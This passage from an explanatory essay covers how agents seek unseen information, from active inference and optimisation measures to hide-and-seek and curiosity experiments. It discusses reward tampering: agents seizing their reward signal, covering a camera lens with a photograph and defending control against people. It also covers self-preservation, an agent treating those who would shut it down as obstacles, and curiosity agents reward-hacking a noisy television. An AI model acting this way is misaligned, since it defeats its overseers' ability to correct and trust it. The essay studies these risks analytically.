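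Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). They argue that surprise exists only relative to a predictive model, and that an animal's model includes expectations about the kind of life it leads. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally among four lit scenes. A dark reading now has a surprise of 3.0 and each lit one 1.44, so the creature leaves the dark room.

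This answers the objection, but only by using *p*(*o*) as a scoring rule. A reading is unsurprising because the creature is built to get that kind of reading, and ln *p*(*o*) is then its score for that reading. A creature that expected darkness 95% of the time would stay in the dark. The reply also gives the creature a reason to prefer light to darkness, but no reason to explore, such as by looking behind a door when it doesn't know what is there.

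For that, the theory's account of action, called active inference, relies on a quantity called expected free energy. The agent has a desired distribution over readings, *p̃*(*o*), and picks the actions that minimise

*G* = −E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*Q*(*x*|*o*) ‖ *Q*(*x*))].

The first term is the expected surprise of the readings, measured against the desired distribution. In the second, *Q*(*x*) is the agent's predicted belief about the hidden state *x* under those actions, *Q*(*x*|*o*) is that belief after the reading, and *D* measures how much the reading changes the belief. The average of *D* is the information the agent expects to gain. *G* subtracts this average, so an agent that minimises *G* seeks information.

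Suppose the agent can stay in the dark or look through a peephole that reveals which of two equally likely states the world is in. Its desired distribution assigns probability 0.4 to the dark reading and 0.3 to each of the two peephole readings.

| | Stay in the dark | Look |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 0.916 | 1.204 |
| Expected information | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy, *G* | 0.916 | 0.511 |

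The agent looks, although it slightly prefers the dark reading. Without the information term it would stay where it was.

Its proponents usually present *G* as what follows when an agent minimises free energy into the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They take the free energy that the theory uses for present readings and extend it to future ones as directly as they can. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, can be written as

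−E[ln *p̃*(*o*|*x*)] + E[*D*(*Q*(*x*|*o*) ‖ *Q*(*x*))].

Here the information term has a plus sign, so it counts against looking. In the peephole example, the two terms add up to 0.511 + 0.693 = 1.204 for looking and 0.916 for staying, so the agent stays in the dark because that total is lower. When the agent's beliefs are exact, the total equals the expected surprise in the first row of the table.

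Millidge and colleagues show that *G* equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information, so on their account the information term is there by construction. They also show that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, so reducing it limits that surprise. *G* is generally a lower bound, and an agent can reduce it by gaining information without reducing surprise.

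They object only to the claim that *G* follows from minimising surprise, not to using it. Their own proposal yields the same information term from a different first principle, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. Their analysis is in discrete time, and they caution that the conclusions may differ in the continuous-time version of the theory.

A surprise-minimising agent could also have reason to leave the dark because what it learns now may help it get the readings it desires later. That is why AIXI explores. In the formalism that Millidge and colleagues examine, however, a policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so the value assigned to looking can't include any improvement in later choices. This may be partly why active inference has needed a separate term for information.

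### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a box that could alter their observations. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for an equivalent by itself. In their main example, a device displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the distal hypothesis, that reward is the number on the display, and the proximal hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera reads.

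The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does, and these include hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the proximal hypothesis against the distal one at little cost, whichever is true.
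5. If no theoretical argument rules out a way of taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably find one.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

Premises 2 to 4 amount to a calculation about the value of information, much like the one for the two rooms. Suppose the display averages 0.6, the agent has *N* steps left, and a test costs it *c* points. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can raise its reward to 1 per step from then on. With *q* as the probability it gives to that hypothesis, testing is worthwhile when

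0.4*qN* > *c*.

If the agent has a thousand steps left and running the test would lose it one point, it runs the test when *q* exceeds 0.0025. Ring and Orseau's bound for the same average reward was 0.71, but that bound is for an agent that commits itself to the box and gets nothing if there isn't one. An agent that can try and then go back needs far less confidence. With only two steps left and the same one-point loss, it would not run the test even if it were certain of the result. The same is true with a thousand steps left if the test would lose it 500 points.

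Under premises 5 and 6, a successful test leads to lasting control. The consequences of that control are more contentious. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

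An agent that already gets full reward can still use more energy to protect it. Suppose it gets 1 point per step for a thousand steps, unless something ends its control, which happens with probability *f* at each step. With *f* = 0.001, it expects about 632 points. Better defences that cut *f* to 0.0001 raise this to 952, and a further cut to 0.00001 raises it to 995. Each improvement adds less than the one before, but if the agent's objective ignores energy use, there is no point at which it should stop. If the objective subtracted points for energy, the agent would stop when the next cut in risk added fewer points than the energy subtracted. The catastrophic conclusion therefore requires that the agent intervenes in its reward, that its defences keep using more resources, and that its objective leaves out the harm this does to other people.

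Most of the replies dispute a particular premise. The most fundamental disputes the first, arguing that an agent trained with reward need not be trying to get reward. It may have learned to like winning at chess, for example, and never consider what its reward consists of. Cohen answers with an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, it has to work out what earns reward in each new game and then do that, whatever its deeper motive. This is a fair argument that such an agent must investigate the score in some settings. But people also work out how a game is scored without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard, so the argument doesn't show that the agent will pursue the reward signal at the expense of everything else.

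The dispute is about what training produces. An agent with a sensor-defined objective optimises its readings by definition, so the reply doesn't apply to it. Even an agent that doesn't care about reward may want to control the reward button, because further training could change its goals, and from outside it would look much the same as an agent that does care about reward.

Cohen accepts that the third premise can fail. An agent that has only seen chess positions would find a world consisting of a chessboard much simpler than one containing a computer that simulates chess. He expects the premise to hold for agents that do useful work in the physical world, because they have to model that world. The fourth premise fails for an agent that has a very short horizon or has stopped learning. The fifth might fail if designers could physically isolate an agent well enough to prove that nothing it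 does during the period it is scored on can interfere with its reward. The sixth premise is about agents far more capable than people, and Cohen does not claim that it holds for an agent only as clever as Einstein.

### What a tampering agent still needs to know

Some agents have no further use for information once they have fixed their own readings, at least while nothing can disturb the arrangement. Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only the part of each reading that carries the reward, so it can leave the rest alone and keep receiving accurate information about the inner environment. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to overwrite the whole reading, so they stop receiving that information.

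In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau allow the environment to read and rewrite the agent's program. They consider a simple case in which the program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to zero. An intact agent can give itself full reward at every step, while the simpleton gets none. Total reward therefore depends only on how many steps the program stays intact, and the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Such an agent values information about anything that might alter its code. The box can't supply that information, so the agent has to get it from the world outside.

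The same change happens to the avoider. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person who opens the boxes will also uncover the robot's lens. If the robot covers the lens and waits, it expects to lose 0.2 points. If it covers the lens and then empties three of the boxes blind, it expects to lose only 0.05. So it still acts on targets it has arranged not to see. A microphone whose readings didn't count towards its score would also be useful if hearing the person approach gave the robot time to hold the cover in place. The robot now has a reason to detect the person, who had no bearing on its score while the cover was secure.

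The blind agents can't watch for threats while their boxes are replacing everything they sense. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in the inner environment, by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating, and then use the box. Alternatively, it might achieve its goal in the inner environment without using the box. The choice depends on the goal and the dangers of pursuing it.

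An agent can also stop searching to avoid damage. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one of two actions deletes the survival agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes that action again, even if the action has become harmless. AIXI with the dogmatic prior gets stuck in the same way.

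## How do weak and strong optimisers differ in what they look for?

Agents with the same sensor-defined objective can look for different things if their capabilities differ. A robot that doesn't know what a lens is will never cover its own, and a robot that can't plan ahead won't empty the boxes before the inspection. Alignment researchers describe such differences as weak and strong optimisation. A strong optimiser chooses from more actions, looks further ahead and has a better model of the world than a weak one. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others, and researchers measure strength in several ways that can give different results.

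### Ways of measuring strength

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed measuring an agent's strength in bits as log₂(1/*p*). Here *p* is the probability that, without any optimisation, an outcome would have come about that the agent considers at least as good as the one it achieved. Each extra bit means that the agent hit a target half as large. LessWrong's reference page *Optimization* gives the example of a solution that would take a million random tries to match, which is 19.9 bits.

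Stronger selection can lead an agent to choose a different kind of plan, even when its objective stays the same. Suppose one plan in a million tampers with the camera, and tampering scores higher than any honest plan. An agent that draws plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one has a 0.1% chance of tampering if it draws a thousand plans, 63% if it draws a million, and 99.995% if it draws ten million. The title of Scott Garrabrant's 2018 post, *Optimization Amplifies*, fits this effect well.

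An agent that can simulate its plans can score each one and discard it before acting. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls this selection and contrasts it with control, where a system gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try many flights and keep the best one. To measure the missile's optimisation in bits, we have to decide what would have happened without its guidance, and there may be no single right answer.

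Demski's examples of control start with a bottle cap, which has no real sensors or actuators. A thermostat corrects any departure from a set temperature, and a guided missile may use a simple model to track its target. A chess program considers many moves before making each one, so it is a controller with a selection process inside it. Demski thinks this design is the best way we know to build a powerful controller. But the search uses a model to score plans, so if the model is inaccurate, a plan that scores well may do badly in the world.

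Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, measures strength by how much disturbance a system can absorb and still reach the same end. A ball dropped anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier on the slope stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint describes the ball alone as a weak degree of optimisation and the ball with the robot as a stronger one. When there is no barrier, the ball reaches the bottom with or without the robot, so its final position does not distinguish the two systems.

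Flint's measure is the most useful for predicting whether an agent will search. If someone moves a target out of view, the agent can recover only by finding it again or finding another. However, an agent may be robust to some disturbances but not others. Flint gives the example of a robot that can cope when someone moves the vase it is carrying, but would stop working after many kinds of small change to the robot itself.

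### What a bit of information is worth

Information theory limits how much looking can help. Suppose a target is in one of eight rooms in a ring on a turntable. The agent may turn the table once, by any number of places, and a fixed camera then photographs the room at the front. The agent scores a point if the target is in the picture.

The target is equally likely to be in any of the eight places on the table, so the uncertainty about its position is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent turns the table without looking, every place remains equally likely and the chance of a hit is 1/8. Suppose instead that an error-free sensor shows whether the target is in the front four places or the back four. If it is at the back, the agent turns the table halfway round. The target is then certain to be in one of the front four places, so the uncertainty is 2 bits and the chance of a hit is 1/4. Each further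 bit of error-free information doubles the chance, to 1/2 and then to 1.

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit of this kind:

Δ*H*_closed ≤ Δ*H*_open + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Δ*H*_closed is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller can respond to a reading. Δ*H*_open is the largest fall the controller could achieve without a reading. The last term, the mutual information, is how many bits of information the controller *C* has about the system's state *X*. For the proof, Touchette and Lloyd enlarge the system until nothing outside affects it, which makes its total entropy constant. Any extra fall in the entropy of *X* must then come from the controller's existing correlation with *X*.

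*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states explicitly that the bound applies to a single action in response to a reading. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

Entropy and the chance of a hit don't always change together, and the chance doubles with each bit only when the sensor makes no errors. If the front-or-back sensor is right only 80% of the time, it provides 0.28 bits. Doubling per bit would raise the chance of a hit from 0.125 to 0.152, but it actually rises to 0.2.

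An agent also needs enough actions to use what it knows. The table compares an agent that can rotate the rooms by any amount with one that can only rotate them by a half turn or not at all. Each bit of information halves the block of neighbouring rooms where the target could be.

| Perfect information | Chance of a hit, any turn | Chance of a hit, halfway turn only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/8 |
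| 1 bit | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 bits | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 bits | 1 | 1/4 |

If the agent can only make a halfway turn, it gains nothing from the second and third bits, so it has no reason to look for them. A bad model can do as much harm as a lack of actions. Suppose an agent has all three bits and can make any turn, but believes the table turns clockwise when it turns anticlockwise. The agent expects to hit every time but hits only a quarter of the time.

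More powerful actions can make information unnecessary. If a chute delivered the target to the front from any room, the agent would use it without looking and remove all 3 bits of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about a controller that can only swap a system's two states or leave them alone. The controller needs information because its actions only rearrange the possibilities. It would need none if it had an action that sent both states to the same state.

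Actions of intermediate power can make a single bit of information more valuable. Suppose one lever tips the contents of the first four rooms into a tray in front of the camera, another does the same for the other four, and the agent can pull only one. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the uncertainty about the target's location from 3 bits to 2. With one bit of information, the agent can pull the right lever and reduce it to zero, which removes two more bits than pulling blindly. This is consistent with the bound because *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the open-loop term as the largest reduction from any starting distribution. If the target were known to be in the first four rooms, the first lever alone would remove 2 bits, so the bound allows a reduction of at least 3 bits with feedback.

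An agent that has a memory and can act several times can also accumulate information. Once the target is in the front half, the front-or-back sensor reports "front" every time, so looking again without turning the table is useless. An agent that remembers this can turn the table two places, so that two of the four possible positions are in the front half and two are in the back, and look again. It then splits the remaining two positions the same way. After three looks it knows exactly where the target is, although each look gives only one bit.

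Some systems generate new uncertainty as fast as an agent can remove it. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, *x*ₙ₊₁ = *r**x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), which is chaotic for some values of *r*. At *r* = 4, a small uncertainty about *x* doubles at each step on average, so a controller that can adjust *r* only slightly around that value needs about one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep an unpredictable target in view has to keep observing it.

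### One camera, six abilities

Suppose a camera on wheels moves around a warehouse. It scores a point for each step when a fixed program finds an orange crate in its picture. Each row of the table adds an ability to the abilities in the rows above.

| Ability added | What the agent pursues | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to the current picture | Crates in view, or posters that resemble them | Follows from the agent's rule |
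| Remembering earlier pictures | A crate that has disappeared behind a rack | Theory, when the same picture can call for different actions |
| Planning a search | The aisles most likely to hold crates, in an efficient order | Theory, when the search gains more points than it loses |
| Inferring things it has never seen | A delivery, from tyre marks or a timetable | Theory, when the agent's model includes deliveries |
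| Moving or adding sensors | Mirrors, open doors, a higher mount for the camera | Theory for an agent that knows of these options; conjecture that trained agents will find them |
| Acting on the scoring sensor | A photograph of a crate to fix over the lens | Theory for some idealised agents; conjecture for real ones |

The memory doesn't need to be a full record of the warehouse. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), which is about agents in text-based environments, requires only that the agent's internal state keep the distinctions between histories that affect what the agent could observe later. The camera's memory must include which rack hid the crate, but not which forklift moved it there, unless that helps predict where the forklift will go next.

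Inference lets the agent pursue a crate that has never appeared in its pictures. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a useful model must predict the effects of the agent's interventions and capture which hidden variables matter for control and which uncertainties remain. Such a model could include the possibility that a lorry is unloading outside. The agent could then go to the loading bay to check, as the agent in the two-room example goes next door.

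Theory gives only conditional support for the claim that agents will go on to move sensors and tamper with them. If the agent's model includes a mirror at the end of an aisle, and predicts that fetching it would gain more points than it loses, the agent will fetch it. But no theorem implies that a trained system's model will include that plan.

Small differences in the model can decide between an honest plan and tampering. Suppose the agent has 200 steps left and has the following options:

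- Reacting to whatever passes keeps a crate in view 20% of the time, for 40 points.
- Searching takes 5 steps to set up and then keeps one in view half the time, for 97.5 points.
- Setting up mirrors takes 30 steps and then works 80% of the time, for 136 points.
- Fixing a photograph over the lens takes 60 steps and then works all the time, for 140 points.

An agent that knows about all four options chooses the photograph. If it doesn't know about the photograph, it sets up mirrors. If there is a 5% chance that fixing the photograph would wreck the camera before it scored anything, the expected score falls to 133 and the mirrors are again the best choice. (Designers may also weaken an optimiser deliberately to keep it from plans of this kind.)

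Agents don't necessarily acquire these behaviours in the order of the table. If a button next to the lens replaced the picture with a stored image of a crate, an agent with no memory and one step of foresight would press it. Tampering requires a strong optimiser only when it is difficult. Stronger agents also don't always search more. Once the photograph is in place, the camera has no reason to look for crates, though it may look out for anyone who might take the photograph down.

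### What a capable agent has to know

Searching for unseen crates takes some kind of model, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that agents that can handle many long tasks must have one. Their proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. We ask the agent to push it a hundred times, and to choose with its first action whether to aim for at most *k* openings or more than *k*. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. We can therefore work out the probability from the agent's choices, even if the agent has never stated it.

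Long goals can reveal an accurate model even in an agent that often fails. If an agent succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to 1,001 sub-goals, the theorem guarantees that the estimate of each transition probability is within 0.071 of the true value.

Rare events are an exception. For an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the bound on the error for an event with probability 0.001 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent may not have to learn some unlikely transitions. If an agent can only reach a sensor's wiring and tamper with it through an unlikely sequence of events, it could therefore be very good at its tasks without knowing about that sequence.

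Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. But as the agents became competent at longer goals, the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of sub-goals. The researchers note that the theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

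Cifuentes's extension of the theorem to agents that see only part of the world requires very little searching. The goals have no time limit, so an agent in complete darkness can pursue them optimally by moving at random after its first action, and it needs to know the probabilities only to choose that action. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if slow success were rewarded less than fast success. Most search problems penalise delay, so we can learn more from the extension about what a capable agent knows than about where it will look.

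Nayebi, whose results concern future readings, also shows that bets at even odds reveal only part of what an agent predicts. An agent that thinks a crate will appear with probability 0.6 bets the same way as one that puts it at 0.9. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the reading and entering a lottery with known odds, which vary from one choice to the next. The odds at which the agent switches to the lottery show roughly what probability it gives the reading. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error (the root mean square) in this estimate is at most 0.05. If the agent's success rate is on average 1% below the best possible, the limit rises to 0.15.

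These limits apply to average performance over the predictions the agent has to make, so a camera that only has to find crates in one aisle may do that well without representing the loading bay.

### Acting at a distance

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, argues that we should call a system an optimiser only if it steers things far from itself. Otherwise even a rock would count, since we could say it optimises for doing whatever it does. By "far" he means many causal steps away. In this sense the camera's future readings are far away, even though the lens is only a few centimetres from the processor. A push on a crate now affects the picture an hour from now through everything that happens to the crate in the meantime.

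Wentworth also argues that things far apart usually affect each other only through a small summary of their details. An hour after the camera pushes the crate into an aisle, the crate's location still depends on which aisle it was, but not on the exact vibrations of the camera's motor. If he is right, an agent that plans far ahead should look mainly for durable facts, such as which doors have locks, and ignore most of the detail in front of it.

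He also proves a limit on such influence. He measures optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the probabilities with the optimiser depart from those in a reference case without it. For instance, if a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots and tipping the box narrows that to 4, the tipping counts as two bits of optimisation.

Now consider two successive layers in a chain of cause and effect, *M* and then *N*, and write *D* for the divergence. We can split the divergence of the pair in two ways:

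*D*(*M*) + *D*(*N*|*M*) = *D*(*N*) + *D*(*M*|*N*).

The optimiser acts only at the start of the chain, so *N* responds to *M* in the same way in both cases and *D*(*N*|*M*) is zero. *D*(*M*|*N*) cannot be negative, so *D*(*N*) ≤ *D*(*M*), meaning bits of optimisation can be lost along the chain but never gained.

Suppose an agent sets a switch, and a series of relays passes the setting on, each copying it correctly nine times in ten. Compared with a random setting, the agent has 1 bit of optimisation at the switch, 0.53 after one relay, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three. To restore the full bit, it has to go to a later relay, check it and correct it. An agent that wants to control distant readings therefore has reason to follow the effects of its actions and look at places where they may have gone wrong. One reader of Wentworth's work pointed out that his simple chain leaves out this repeated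 checking.

The number of bits also depends on the reference case. A fixed sequence of ten presses on a two-button controller has 10 bits relative to random pressing, so any outcome it guarantees must have had at least a 1 in 1,024 chance under random pressing. But if the reference case is an agent that never presses anything, the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no useful limit.

The number of bits also doesn't indicate how much of the world an action changes. In the discussion of the theorem, one reader imagined sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligence. The message would contain few bits but have enormous consequences. Wentworth replied that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aimed at. So the theorem limits how precisely an agent can steer distant events, but a weak optimiser may still set off a very large change that it cannot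 direct.

### Long horizons and persistent goals

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, makes the stronger claim that a system that reliably finishes long-horizon projects must keep returning to the same target and finding new ways to reach it. Long projects in the real world run into obstacles that nobody could have listed in advance, because much of the world is out of view, and a system that drifts towards a different target after every obstacle will rarely finish. Soares says that a system that keeps returning to its target "wants" it in a purely behavioural sense, which implies nothing about feelings. A blender does not want to blend apples, but we might start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

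If someone locks an aisle where there are usually crates, a camera with this persistence will look for another entrance or the key, and may try to find out who locks the aisle and when. None of these has ever earned it a point, and it had no reason to look for them while the aisle was open. On Soares's account, we should expect more of these searches from systems that are better at long tasks.

Soares also thinks that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its designers trained it on. Humans, for example, evolved to want good food and friends, which led to more descendants in the past, but they later invented birth control. He expects that a system good at removing obstacles would treat people who tried to shut it down as obstacles too. He admits that he gives less argument for the claim about targets than for the connection between long tasks and persistence.

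That basic connection is partly true by definition, as Soares half concedes. If "wanting" an outcome means bringing it about despite obstacles, then any system that does this wants the outcome. The empirical claim is that persistence learned on one set of obstacles will extend to others. Flint's account suggests a reason to doubt this, because a system can be robust to one kind of disturbance and not to another. A chess program responds to every move its opponent makes but does nothing to stop a person from unplugging it. Soares can answer that a chess program works in a tiny, fully visible world, while a system that runs a long project has to deal with people and power supplies as part of the job.

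A long project also doesn't require a single agent with a long-term goal. Flint discusses Eric Drexler's view that many useful AI systems are services rather than goal-directed agents, and a series of services could each do one short task and stop. But the group could still keep returning to its target, even if no single service did. In Flint's example, a team building a house does this when it replaces any walls that someone removes overnight.

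The theorems about world models do not settle the dispute. The agents that Richens and colleagues study pursue whatever goal someone gives them, and their models would be just as useful for a different goal. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change to it can give it a new target. A warehouse camera could search very persistently for crates and still stop as soon as someone changed its instructions. That would depend on whether its training had taught it to treat a change of instructions as part of the task or as an obstacle.

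## Do trained agents search for what they cannot see?

The theoretical arguments assume that agents choose well. Training may not produce agents that do, so the question needs experiments. When interpreting them, we should distinguish what training discovers from what the agent discovers. Over millions of attempts, training strengthens whatever scored well, so it can build in a clever routine that the agent never had to work out. The agent itself searches only if it looks for something during an attempt and acts on what it finds.

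### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every seeker scored +1 if any seeker had a hider in line of sight, and −1 otherwise. The hiders scored the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, but for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

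An agent sensed other agents and objects only when they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, although it also had 30 range sensors pointing in all directions. It had a memory, and it got no reward for exploring or for touching boxes or ramps. The seekers' reward was close to a sensor-defined objective, except that a seeker was also rewarded for hiders that only a team-mate could see.

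As the teams trained against each other, each new strategy gave the other side a new problem.

| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
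| 380 million | Seekers | Use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the hiders' defence against ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride boxes because they could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

The seekers' use of ramps matches the argument from future readings. Suppose the hiders have sealed themselves in. A seeker that waits outside loses a point on each of the 144 scored steps. If it spends 40 steps fetching a ramp and then keeps a hider in view, it scores −40 + 104 = 64. The seeker gets no reward for moving the ramp, and the hider is out of sight while it does so. Similarly, the hiders' actions in the first 96 steps affect their reward only later.

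The experiment is weaker evidence that a seeker itself searches. Seekers started using ramps only after about 75 million further games, so the trick could have come from trial and error during training. A seeker that has learned to take ramps to shelters doesn't need any belief about who is inside.

Baker and colleagues tested separately whether the agents kept track of hidden things. An agent fixed in place watched six boxes move left or right until a wall hid them. The researchers then used a small classifier to predict from the agent's memory how many boxes had gone each way. Its predictions were slightly less accurate for agents trained on hide-and-seek than for agents trained to visit unfamiliar states. But after further training, the hide-and-seek agents were slightly better than the others at locking four boxes in an order they could discover only by trial and error. The researchers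 suggest that the skills from hide-and-seek were entangled in the network and hard to reuse.

The strategies also depended on the training conditions. Fewer of the stages appeared when the arena varied less from game to game, and two runs with smaller batches of data never converged.

### Following a lost scent

A target that the agent can never see makes a better test. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained agents that moved at roughly the speed of a fruit fly to find the source of a smell in a windy arena of 120 square metres. At each step the agent received only three numbers, two for the wind relative to its heading and one for the local odour concentration. The odour came in separate puffs, so the agent often smelled nothing even when on the right course.

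The agent got a large reward for reaching the source and a small one for getting closer to it. It lost points for taking a long time and for straying too far from the plume. This is an environmental objective, because the agent earned nothing for smelling the odour and its reward depended on distances it could not sense. The small reward for getting closer gave training frequent hints about where the source was, which makes the result less impressive than if the agent had learned only from reaching the source.

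The trained agents' behaviour depended on how long ago they had last smelled the odour. When the gaps were under half a second, they moved quickly towards the source or skimmed along the edge of the plume. After about half a second without odour, they made large movements, usually across the wind. After more than a second or so, they began to spiral or swing from side to side. Flying insects also surge upwind while they can smell a plume and fly across the wind when they lose it, though they don't usually spiral.

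So the agents did search for something they had stopped sensing, within a single flight of at most 12 seconds. To find out how much this depended on memory, the researchers compared two types of network. Recurrent networks can in principle carry information across a whole flight, while the others saw only their last 2 to 12 readings, which cover less than half a second. The researchers trained 14 networks of each type and compared the best five of each. The recurrent networks generally did better, especially when the wind kept changing direction.

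Part of that advantage may have come from training, since the recurrent networks trained for five million steps and the others for only two million. Comparing the limited-memory networks with each other avoids this problem. Longer histories helped them when the wind changed direction but made no statistically significant difference when it was constant. This matches the theoretical prediction that memory matters when the same reading can require different actions. In a steady wind, an agent that smells odour can head upwind regardless of what happened before.

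Singh and colleagues also looked for information about the past in the recurrent networks. They trained a classifier to predict an agent's next action. Using only the current readings, it was right 49% to 74% of the time, depending on the agent. When it also had four quantities that the networks had learned to represent, such as recent average odour, its accuracy rose to between 67% and 84%. The time since the agent last met the plume was always among the two most useful inputs.

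After the wind had turned by 45 degrees, one agent studied in detail flew on average at about 45 degrees to the wind, along the centre line of the odour already in the air, rather than straight upwind. It could not have found that line from any single reading. The agent also had no map of probabilities for the source's location, which infotaxis needs, so an agent can search quite well with a much simpler summary of its past.

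*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, also reports how quickly the agents' networks changed activity. In four of the five agents, the network took significantly longer to settle into the activity typical of being lost after the agent left the plume than to return to tracking after the agent found it again. A brief gap in the odour therefore did not end the pursuit.

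### The noisy television

Some designers reward exploration directly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for surprise, measured as the error of a network that learned to predict features of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The prediction-seeking agent in the delusion-box argument had the opposite objective, since it gained from readings it expected.

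The best version of the curious agent collected more points than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games, although its training did not use the points. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

The weakness of this reward is that some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. The usual example is a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses the remote control. Suppose the reward is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to what it saw. With 30 equally likely channels, every press earns ln 30, or about 3.4, however many came before. If a new room earns 50 on the first visit and the reward halves with each later visit, all the visits together earn less than 100, which the television exceeds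 after 30 presses.

Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from a goal worth one point, and it had an extra action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training some agents learned to reach the goal consistently, so calling them "trapped" would overstate the effect.

The remote control matters because one of their methods learned its features by inferring the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Such features can leave out things that the agent's actions don't affect, perhaps including a television that changes by itself. They no longer filter out the television once the agent can change the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed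 rewarding prediction error and then, once the problem became clear, rewarding the fall in error over time instead. Under the second rule, an agent that has already learned how likely each channel is earns no reward from the television.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, because it has no value of information but earns more curiosity reward than anything else. The paper suggests using the prediction error as a potential, so the agent gains points when the error rises and loses them when it falls. The agent then gains points once when it turns towards the television and loses them when it turns away, so it can't accumulate points by staying.

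*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the agent has to predict. A fixed network with random weights converts each observation into features, and a second network learns to predict those features. The features of a picture the agent has seen many times become easy to predict, even if the agent could not have known that the picture would come next. The method passed the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that had been very hard for reinforcement learning. As *BAMDP Shaping* points out, this solves the problem of a television with a few fixed pictures, but one that showed an endless series of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever.

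Baker and colleagues found a related problem when they rewarded agents in the hide-and-seek arena for reaching rarely visited states. When the state included only the boxes' positions, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it included everything the agents observed, they moved less and barely touched the boxes, presumably because new states were so easy to reach. A reward for novelty doesn't specify which unseen things matter, whereas the seekers' score in hide-and-seek depended on finding the hiders.

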